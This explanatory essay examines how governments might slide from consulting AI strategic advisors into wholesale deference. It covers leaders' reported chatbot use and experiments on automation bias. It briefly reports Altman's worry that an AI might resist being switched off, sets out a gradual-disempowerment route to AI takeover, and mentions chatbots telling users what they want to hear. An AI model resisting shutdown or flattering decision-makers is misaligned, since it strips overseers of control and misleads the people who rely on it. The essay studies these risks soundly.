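# Wholesale deference to AI strategic advisors and the loss of political judgment

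## What separates consulting an AI advisor from deferring to it?

An AI strategic advisor recommends what a state should do in foreign, security or domestic policy, rather than only gathering or summarising information. A government can consult such a system as it consults its own experts, weighing the answer against others. Wholesale deference is the habit of routinely adopting the system's recommendations on most issues without forming an independent view. A government could drift into this habit without passing a law or making an announcement.

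Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, outlined such a case on July 22, 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital rules. When an audience member asked what kept him up at night, he gave three answers, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). The first was that a hostile actor might get superintelligence first and misuse it, and the second was that an AI might resist being switched off. The third, which he found harder to picture, was that the models might "kind of accidentally take over the world" without ever turning against anyone, as people come to depend on systems they cannot understand and society veers in a strange direction.

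As a long-term example, he asked what would happen if "the President of the United States cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" and cannot really understand it either. (ChatGPT-7 was a hypothetical future model.) He imagined handing over his own company in the same way. He allowed that each handover "might be the right decision in any individual case", but he worried that together they would move a significant part of society's decision-making to a system that keeps changing in ways people don't fully follow.

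Nobody seizes power in this scenario, which puts it close to what some AI researchers call gradual disempowerment. It doesn't depend on persuasion either, although Altman has also described a version that does. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried that a model in conversation with the whole world might subtly convince people of something without any intent. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade. That is a fair answer to the October version, but it doesn't address the July one, in which a president can keep every opinion she holds and still sign what the model recommends because she has learned that her own amendments tend to make things worse.

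Formal authority is the right to decide, and effective authority is actual control over what gets decided. The president in Altman's example keeps all of her formal authority. Altman has since said that heavy reliance on AI need not mean an "AI president". In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he argued that a person must still stand behind decisions, while the job becomes supervising AI systems and deciding how far to trust their outputs. How much effective authority that person keeps depends on how well the supervision works.

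### One sanctions decision at four stages

Suppose American officials suspect a mid-sized bank in a friendly country of moving money for another state's missile programme. Someone proposes blocking the bank's property, which means freezing it and forbidding all dealings in it without official permission. In *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021), the U.S. Treasury committed to asking five questions about any sanctions action. Does it serve a clear objective within a wider strategy? Is it the right tool? Has anyone allowed for the side effects on the American economy, allies and third parties? Is there a plan for working with allies? Will others understand it, and can officials enforce it and, where possible, reverse it?

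Some of this is research, such as checking the payment records to see whether the money moved. Deciding whether stopping it is worth a quarrel with a friendly government takes political judgment, the ability to weigh competing aims, interests and timing under uncertainty and to answer for the choice. An AI could enter the decision at any of four stages: fact-finding, drafting, checking and approval.

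At the fact-finding stage, the AI pulls ownership records, traces payments and summarises foreign press coverage. Strictly speaking, it is not yet a strategic advisor, because an official has already framed the question and officials think up the possible answers: block the bank, warn it privately, go to the ally's regulator, or wait. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a close parallel, in which a researcher has an AI summarise articles she has already selected. The tool has authority only to produce a draft, which she must check against the originals. An analyst who opens the original records can likewise notice a mistake in the summary, but will struggle to notice that a relevant record is missing. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, makes a general point that applies fairly well to ministries too, which is that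 an actor who controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without having any right to approve it.

Officials defer more when they pose the question but have the AI write the options paper, which might set out five courses of action with their costs and the likely reactions. An official can argue with any of the five, but will find it much harder to notice a sixth that the AI left out, such as a quiet word with the ally's central bank, especially if they have never handled a similar case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), summing up earlier research, warns that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when those people keep final approval. That research concerns AI users in general, and a deputy secretary with twenty years' experience may be less easily influenced.

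In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the Africa scholar Alex de Waal describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president. He asked for the scenarios and risks of joining Israel in an attack on Iran, using only material public by February 26, 2026. In about four minutes, Claude produced a memo with four scenarios and their odds, including 10–15 percent for a rapid political collapse in Iran and 40–50 percent for a prolonged regional war. The memo closed with alternatives to attacking, which the prompt had not requested. De Waal framed the question, and Claude supplied the outcomes, the odds and the other courses of action. He confirmed that every source predated the cut-off, but that check could not show whether the odds were sensible.

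In his talk, Altman recalled that after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a machine that offered ten moves and a human who picked the best one together played better than either alone. By his account, this lasted a few months, until the machines got so strong that the human only made things worse. The analogy to drafting is limited because a chess move helps to win or lose a game under fixed rules, while the bank decision serves several aims that ministers rank differently, and choosing the ranking is part of the decision.

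At the checking stage the AI recommends one course: block the bank on Friday, exempt humanitarian payments and tell the ally an hour beforehand. The AI has now done much of the framing, because its recommendation already rests on a judgment about what matters (here, that surprise is worth more than the ally's goodwill). Staff then test the recommendation by working through the Treasury's five questions on their own, opening the payment records, calling the State Department and asking for the strongest case for waiting. Either staff or the AI can propose alternatives. Staff are well placed to notice an error only if they have what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists as adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. An expert who has ten minutes to check the recommendation while the minister is already on the phone to the press office lacks the time and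 the practical ability to refuse.

When the same recommendation, word for word, arrives at the approval stage, an official reads the summary, confirms that the lawyers have cleared it and signs. The AI has framed the question and produced any alternatives in the paper. The people most likely to notice an error are now the bank's lawyers and the ally's foreign ministry, after the freeze has taken effect.

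Rubber-stamping is formally approving a recommendation without examining it. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on its failure to flag a problem, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. An analyst shows automation bias if she passes on the AI's claim that payments continue despite having a cable reporting that the bank closed the suspect accounts in spring, or if she ignores a suspicious shell company because the screening software didn't flag it. Unlike automation bias, rubber-stamping can happen even when the recommendation is sound. Checking can turn into rubber-stamping without anyone intending it, partly because supervisors get little practice when a machine is reliable, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

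A government can approve a single AI recommendation without deferring wholesale. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews research on individual users and reports that their reliance ranges from treating AI as an instrument to near-total deference, and varies with task, domain and expertise. Government offices probably vary too. By 2021 the Treasury's sanctions office had made more than 12,000 designations, and approving a routine addition on an AI's recommendation alone might be sensible triage. Deference is wholesale when the government decides about the bank, the budget and going to war in the same way.

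Deference comes in degrees. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) asks how much special weight a person should rationally give to the views of an authority she recognises as such. An official could give the AI's view a great deal of weight and still hold a view of her own, but under wholesale deference she has none to weigh against it.

The four stages draw partly on the scales engineers have used for decades to grade automation. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats as the origin of these scales, dealt with the remote operation of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the tasks machines can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The most recent scale that fits the subject is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*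 (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the consultant level, the agent leads the work and consults the human, so the human is already advising the agent. At the approver level, the paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem.

These scales would miss the step that matters most in the bank case. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of how capable the agent is. But staff can either check or approve the same memo from the same software, so the difference lies in what they do. Office rules influence which they do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two arrangements. In one, staff may question an AI's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same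 recommendations become defaults, and employees must justify overriding them.

### What a signature leaves out

Whichever stage a government is in, the bank decision ends with an authorised official's name on an order. The signature proves that someone used their formal authority, but not that anyone opened the payment records. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes officials still signing off at the end while judgment moves to the earlier layer that filters the records and drafts the decision. Feng and colleagues make a related point about safety tests. An agent that earns money on its own may look riskier than one that needs permission, but the risks are similar if a user grants that permission with a simple approval.

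Counting overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation, is a poor way to tell whether a department is consulting its AI advisor or deferring to it. Suppose the advisor is right 95 times in 100, its errors are independent, and the department asks it about twenty major decisions a year. Staff who catch every mistake will override it once a year on average, while staff who catch none will never override it. But there is a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) that the advisor makes no mistakes in a given year, and then both groups will have zero overrides. Telling them apart takes longer as the advisor becomes more accurate.

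Better evidence comes from the work done before the signature. Successive drafts show whether staff changed the substance, for example by widening the humanitarian exemption after a call to an aid agency, or only corrected punctuation. It also helps to know whether a person added any of the options, such as the approach to the ally's regulator, and whether that option survived into the final paper. Recorded reasons are most useful when an official wrote them before seeing the AI's recommendation, because reasons written afterwards may only paraphrase it.

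Niu proposes that organisations log what evidence the system showed and omitted, which options the interface offered, and what happened when users dissented or asked for verification. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy from logs of user involvement, by finding the least human help it needs to reach a set score. A government would instead have to ask how much its staff contributed when the system did not require them to contribute anything.

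All of these traces can mislead. A lack of edits may just mean that the draft was good. Officials who know that someone is counting edits will make edits, and a chatbot can write reasons for an override as easily as reasons for agreement. The traces are stronger evidence against a department's claim that it checks the AI's advice than for it. The claim is hard to believe if the department has a year of unaltered drafts, no options of its own and no reasons in its own words.

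### How human advisers differ

Leaders signed papers they had not written and only half understood long before AI, and human advisers flatter, omit and get things wrong. But a leader normally has several human advisers. The Treasury's review assigns the lead on the foreign-policy goals behind sanctions to the State Department and the National Security Council, and lists the Justice Department as another partner, so the bank proposal would pass through offices with different interests. Even the two former Treasury secretaries quoted in the review stress different dangers, with Steven Mnuchin pointing to the long-term effect on the global currency and Jack Lew to the impulse to use sanctions too lightly. A president who hears such people disagree learns what is uncertain without having to master bank supervision. If the Treasury, the State Department and the White House all ask the same model,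 they may get one opinion three times and take it for consensus. Using several models would help, though how much depends on how far their errors overlap.

A president can also dismiss a human adviser, and a legislature can summon one to explain himself. Advisers know this when they write the memo. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* notes that an organisation's rules can give a machine's outputs authority, even though the system doesn't hold authority as a person in a role does. If the bank turns out to be innocent, a government can cancel its contract with the AI supplier, but the official who signed the order still has to answer for it. If he only approved the order, he may be unable to explain why it named that bank.

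## How much do leaders and their staffs already rely on AI advice?

Outsiders almost never see the drafts and dated notes that would show whether a leader consults an AI advisor or defers to it. The public evidence consists of leaders' remarks about themselves, a few official disclosures, and press reports that often rely on anonymous sources. Nearly all of it concerns general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. A chatbot acts as an AI strategic advisor only when someone asks it what the state should do, and in most known cases leaders seem to have asked for less than that.

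### Leaders on their own habits

In 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, objected that voters expect leaders to make judgment calls themselves, and that policy ideas typed into a foreign company's product may end up outside the government's control. He also quoted a Swedish columnist's complaint that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. If that is true, the flaw is especially damaging when leaders want a second opinion, because they need to find out whether someone disagrees.

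A second opinion also implies a first one. If that was Kristersson's own view or a paper from his officials, he was using ChatGPT to check human work, whereas in the sanctions example staff check the AI's recommendation. But "second opinion" could cover both fact-finding, such as asking how other countries tax diesel, and a request for a recommendation, such as asking which of two tax plans to adopt. His remark is confirmed, but it doesn't show which kind of question he asked.

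Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that he uses AI regularly and finds it promising "if we also keep our critical thinking". He has encouraged parliament to run bills through AI to catch mistakes, after a member of the public built an AI tool that found errors in draft legislation on online casinos that were costing the state about €2 million a month in tax. This is proofreading, and a lawyer can confirm each error by reading the clause.

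In Britain, the response to a freedom of information request showed that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to the technology news site Tech.eu. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. Asking for policy advice goes beyond fact-finding, so Kyle may have reached the drafting stage, though a technology secretary who uses ChatGPT also learns about a product that his department makes policy on. The disclosure about Kendall and Narayan covers only ministerial business. Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information, and a minister can't keep what he reads privately from influencing his decisions at work.

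South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, made a stronger claim than any of them. Before taking office, he said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. He was describing his ordinary working habits, not an experiment. This is still fact-finding, but a politician who gets his analysis mainly from one chatbot has fewer people around him who would notice when it is wrong.

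### Lee and "I asked Gemini"

South Korean President Lee's use of AI became a national argument in October 2026. The country had just launched the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On October 20, the investigation agency's first head attended a Cabinet meeting that Lee chaired. The heads of investigative bodies had stayed away by custom, and the opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that Lee posted an answer from Google's AI assistant on X the next day, under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer said that keeping the two agencies' chiefs out of Cabinet contradicts the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority.

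Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves and got answers that suited them. Kim Jae-won, a senior figure in the People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received a warning that it could make their independence appear compromised. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Politicians soon cited the chatbot on whether Lee's suspended criminal trials should resume.

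These answers conflict less than the politicians implied, because Lee's was about what the law permits and Kim's was about what the public might think. Attendance can be legal and still be a bad idea. The experts whom 백, 김 and 홍 interviewed in *李대통령 인용한 AI의 '배석불가는 위헌적 억지'...법조계 물어보니* divided along much the same line. Choi Hyun-sun, a professor of public administration, thought that the president's supervisory power allows the chiefs to attend. Cha Jin-a, a law professor, agreed that the person chairing a Cabinet meeting may invite them, but argued that the custom of staying away protects trust in investigations and should continue. Statutes alone can't settle the choice between openness in Cabinet and distance from investigators, which takes political judgment.

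On the four-stage scale, Lee's post falls outside the decision, because he had called for the chiefs to attend since January and the first of them had already done so when he published Gemini's answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said that Lee had used Gemini to check facts about the law, not to ask how to govern. Lee gave a blunter reason on October 22. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* reports him saying that he quoted Gemini to let his critics feel how elementary their mistake was, and that he already knew the law. Both explanations are self-serving, but the dates support them.

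So the episode is poor evidence of deference, but it does show a different risk, that a president expects a chatbot's answer to carry weight with the public. A Korean journalist asked Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, about the case. In Bryson (2026), *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, she replies that leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She warns that even when a chatbot lists a source, there is no reason to believe its answer came from there. Readers can still open the source, and Lee's critics could look up the act he cited.

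### Trump and Grok

The most serious report concerns Donald Trump. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME magazine profile, describes a private Oval Office meeting in December 2025 with Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. In the passage, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces, an official who was present recalls Grok answering that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

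American forces seized Maduro on January 3, 2026, and Venezuelans did celebrate in the streets. Those events are public. The conversation with Grok is credible but unconfirmed, because it rests on TIME's account of an official it does not name. The idea that Grok's answer led to the operation is speculation. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined it, and *Dezvăluire Time*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, points out that Grok does not recommend the capture anywhere in TIME's account. Senior House Democrats have asked the White House to preserve its chatbot records, which could at least confirm the wording of the question.

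The timing also gives reason for doubt. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on boats that he alleged were carrying drugs. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI* (2026), the meeting took place during an American campaign that included a maritime blockade and the designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organisation. Trump's question already contained the option of capturing Maduro, so on the reported facts a person had framed the choice and asked the AI for a forecast. That belongs at the fact-finding stage, but it is more consequential than tracing a payment, because nobody can look up how a population will react, and a president who expects cheering crowds has one less reason to hesitate.

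Trump's reaction may matter more than Grok's answer. According to TIME, officials said that he came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Grok had got one prediction right, but a poor advisor would probably have given the same answer, since Maduro's unpopularity was well known. Suppose an excellent advisor would predict celebrations 95 percent of the time and a mediocre one 90 percent of the time. Someone who first thought Grok equally likely to be excellent or mediocre should, after the celebrations, put the chance that it is excellent at about 51 percent (0.95 divided by 1.85). The prediction also left out harder questions, such as who would govern Venezuela next and what neighbouring states would do. A leader who gives an AI more credit than one such prediction justifies may consult it sooner next time and ask for more, perhaps including a recommendation.

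### Albania's AI minister

Of the countries discussed here, only Albania has announced something like the approval stage. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant with a human-looking avatar, as the minister responsible for public procurement. He said decisions on public tenders would move to it step by step to remove corruption. Tavares cites both the project and Kristersson's remark as evidence that politicians are mistaking hype for strategy.

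Diella, the software that Albania gave the title of minister, would not be an AI strategic advisor even if it worked exactly as Prime Minister Edi Rama promised. Choosing among bids for a road contract against published criteria is a narrow administrative task, and a losing bidder can complain. Outsiders can also learn little from the title about how many tenders Diella decides or whether an official still reviews the results. The Albanian case shows that a government can announce a transfer of authority to AI and expect to gain politically from it, but it is not an example of a cabinet handing over its foreign or budget policy.

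### What the staff use

The British government confirmed that Kendall and Narayan do not use chatbots in their ministerial work, but its spokesperson added that officials "are using a range of AI tools to support the work that they direct". Those officials account for much more AI use than ministers do, and their use is better documented.

One of the tools is Consult, part of Humphrey, a suite for civil servants. Officials used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to an independent review of the water sector. According to government figures reported by Stokel-Walker, it sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The government estimates that using AI for such work everywhere could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

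Those 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all and must have checked a sample, or the themes themselves. That may be reasonable, since officials who read thousands of letters also get tired and make mistakes, but the experts could still have missed a theme that Consult didn't identify. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check whether the themes and sentiment are accurate.

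In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants three months' access to Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant built into office software. It reported the following June that they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure is based on participants' own estimates of time saved, so it doesn't show whether they checked what Copilot wrote. An official who spends ten minutes rewriting a weak draft and one who forwards it unread may both report a saving.

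The strongest claims about Britain come from Will Dunn, business editor of the New Statesman, who interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and MPs for *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026). Officials involved in the government's use of AI told him that an Act of Parliament contains text written by a language model, and that they had decided not to publicise it. Dunn also reports that officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets budgets across the government. Most of his interviewees spoke anonymously, and other journalists would need the name of the Act and the wording of the passage to check the claim about AI-written law.

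If both claims are true, AI was used to draft part of a statute and to analyse bids in the Spending Review. Parliament still voted on the statute's words, though MPs who didn't know that a model had written some of them had no reason to read those with extra care. The importance of the Spending Review example depends on what "analyse" meant. Extracting the staffing costs from each bid would be research, but ranking the bids by value for money would in effect recommend which departments should lose. Dunn interprets all this as a quiet handing over of control, but his examples show only that officials used AI in their work, not how often they adopted its conclusions unexamined.

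The American evidence is patchier, but some of it concerns war. ProTV reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in June 2026 that the department had used Grok during the war with Iran to support the deployment of forces and the selection of targets. Because he was speaking for his own institution, this is firmer evidence than the story of Trump's evening with Grok, but it does not establish how much the staff relied on Grok's output. The Democrats' letter to the White House also mentions a misidentified Chinese ship and a strike on an Iranian school as possible AI failures, but neither case establishes a role for Grok. The Treasury is among the civilian departments using Grok to varying degrees, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft supporting text for new rules.

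### Why staff use may matter more

AI could influence the minister in the sanctions example even if she has never opened a chatbot. An official might ask one to draft the options paper, a colleague might use another to cut it to a page, and the minister would then pick from the three remaining choices. AI would have shaped her decision at the fact-finding and drafting stages without her knowing it, and a freedom of information request about her own use would correctly find no record. The British spokesperson's statement that ministers concentrate on steering the work and making the final decisions describes only their formal authority.

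Staff also use AI far more often than leaders do, on routine papers that no journalist will write about, and their habits outlast any one leader. A president's use of Grok in office ends with his term, but a department that has drafted its options papers with AI for five years will keep doing so under the next minister.

In a crisis, one private conversation between a leader and a chatbot could matter more than many routine drafts that officials write with AI. Colleagues normally review an official's draft and can object to it, but a leader who questions a chatbot in private bypasses everyone who might have corrected the answer, and can then overrule whole departments because of it.

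On the public record, leaders use AI mostly for fact-finding and occasionally for drafting, while their staffs use it for both. There is no public case of a government approving an AI's recommendation on foreign, security or budget policy without examining it, let alone doing so routinely. This is only weak reassurance, because people who use AI for political writing seldom say so. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes a study in which researchers there and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden trained software to detect AI-assisted writing, then examined passages from around 4,200 motions submitted to the Westminster parliament. They found that politicians had written a growing number with AI help, and none had disclosed it. Such detectors make mistakes, and a motion does not commit the government to anything. But undisclosed AI use would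 be harder to detect in a confidential options paper, which the public cannot check.

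## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong?

The public record shows that leaders and their staffs consult AI, but not whether they would notice if it were wrong. Experimenters can test whether people notice by deliberately giving them wrong advice. People often follow it, though how often depends heavily on the set-up. In one experiment, young adults changed their answer to match an AI's wrong answer about 18 percent of the time. In another, people who had asked a chatbot for help accepted its wrong answer about 80 percent of the time.

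A person who ignored every AI recommendation would never follow a wrong one, but would also reject advice that was better than the alternative, a mistake called algorithm aversion. A good experiment therefore has to test both whether people reject bad advice and whether they accept good advice.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The teammate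 was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and its recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much they had heard about the subject. The estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20 percent at the bottom of that scale, 25 percent near the middle and 16 percent at the top. The peak was close to the average score, so the people most willing to switch were fairly typical members of the public.

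The curve counts every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or caused one. The most knowledgeable participants switched even less than the least knowledgeable, so on this measure alone they might be the most averse to AI advice. Another of the paper's results gives better support. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI grew. There are also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

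Many participants were close to guessing. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer over that of a system they believe is well tested, so it would be unfair to call every switch to the system's answer a bias.

### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful viewer could check the advice against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent.

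Those percentages look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers kept only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates may still understate the problem, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted their correct one, and the public about 35 percent.

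Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but that conclusion is shaky. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets times five rounds times 44 percent is 519). So it apparently counts as a rejection every case in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

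The cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were also more likely to be studying science or engineering (59 percent against 36 percent) and to be male (72 percent against 43 percent). They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets also paid attention to whether the advisor had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the advice came from a well-tested source and in 4.6 percent when the source was still in training. The public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of trials, respectively.

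Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably explains the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. Selection could also explain it, since West Point chooses its students and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part. Timing could too, since the public answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets in 2025. Once the analysis took account of whether a participant was a cadet, a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer errors, so the cadets' advantage may not have come from knowing more about AI. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

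### A chatbot that gives wrong answers on purpose

In the aircraft task, people got advice they hadn't asked for, after they had answered. An official with ChatGPT open can ask it before thinking about the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested something closer to that in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

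Participants worked through seven puzzles with ChatGPT built into the survey page, and could consult it as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

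Without the chatbot, people solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. With it, they solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and lets it replace their own reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. Cognitive surrender resembles wholesale deference, but over a single puzzle.

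The 80 percent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answers unaided. Compared with working unaided, using a wrong chatbot lowered the average score by about 14 percentage points. On these numbers, having the chatbot would raise the average score as long as it was right on more than about 36 percent of the puzzles (the value of *p* at which 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) equals 45.8). The researchers also could not distinguish people who read the explanation, weighed it and found it convincing from those who copied the answer without reading it.

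In the third experiment, some of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, against 20.0 percent for people with neither payment nor feedback, and they followed correct advice slightly more often. So people can get better at telling good advice from bad quite quickly. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers they asked for, and because the researchers introduced payment and feedback together, it is impossible to tell which one caused the improvement.

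People may well resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer first, as they did in the aircraft task, but these experiments can't show it. They used different tasks and time limits, and people who choose to open a chatbot are probably less sure of the answer than people who receive advice whether they want it or not.

### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between weak automation bias, where someone follows a wrong recommendation without looking at the evidence against it, and strong automation bias, where they look at that evidence and follow the recommendation anyway. For example, a sanctions analyst might have a cable that contradicts an AI's claim that payments continue. Her bias is weak if she passes on the claim without opening the cable, and strong if she reads the cable first and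 still passes on the claim.

Weak bias is called weak because the person engaged little with the evidence, not because it does little damage. Jovchevski and colleagues treat it as a kind of negligence. They treat strong bias as epistemic deference, in which a person gives the machine's judgment more authority than her own because it comes from the machine. They exclude cases in which checking was impractical, for instance because a commander gave analysts an unmanageable workload.

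Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. When the system gave wrong advice in simple cases, students acted on it often enough to make 65.8 percent more errors of that type than students without the system, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. The distinction is harder to apply to a well-known 1992 cockpit study. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 percent did so, compared with 25 percent of those who used a traditional checklist. The percentages alone don't show how many of those pilots had read their instruments and disregarded them.

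Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own estimate for a contradictory one from the AI, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, about 7 percent of all cases.

An anonymous reviewer of their paper objected that these experts may simply have lacked confidence in their own estimates and sensibly relied on a tool that had served them well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. He knows that the AI's data contain too few people with such earnings,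 but he accepts its high-risk label because the system is usually right.

The loan officer is a convincing case because he knows of a specific flaw that affects this decision. The pathologists are a less convincing case. Sensible users of a good but imperfect system will sometimes follow its wrong advice, so the number of bad switches does not show that the pathologists trusted it too much. If the AI's contradictory estimates and the experts' own had been equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

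Better evidence comes from another experiment they describe. Players in a game judged from a stranger's record whether he would cooperate, then chose whether to cooperate with him. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 percent did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect, so it was the AI label that led many players to act against their own judgment.

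### Advice that fits what people already think

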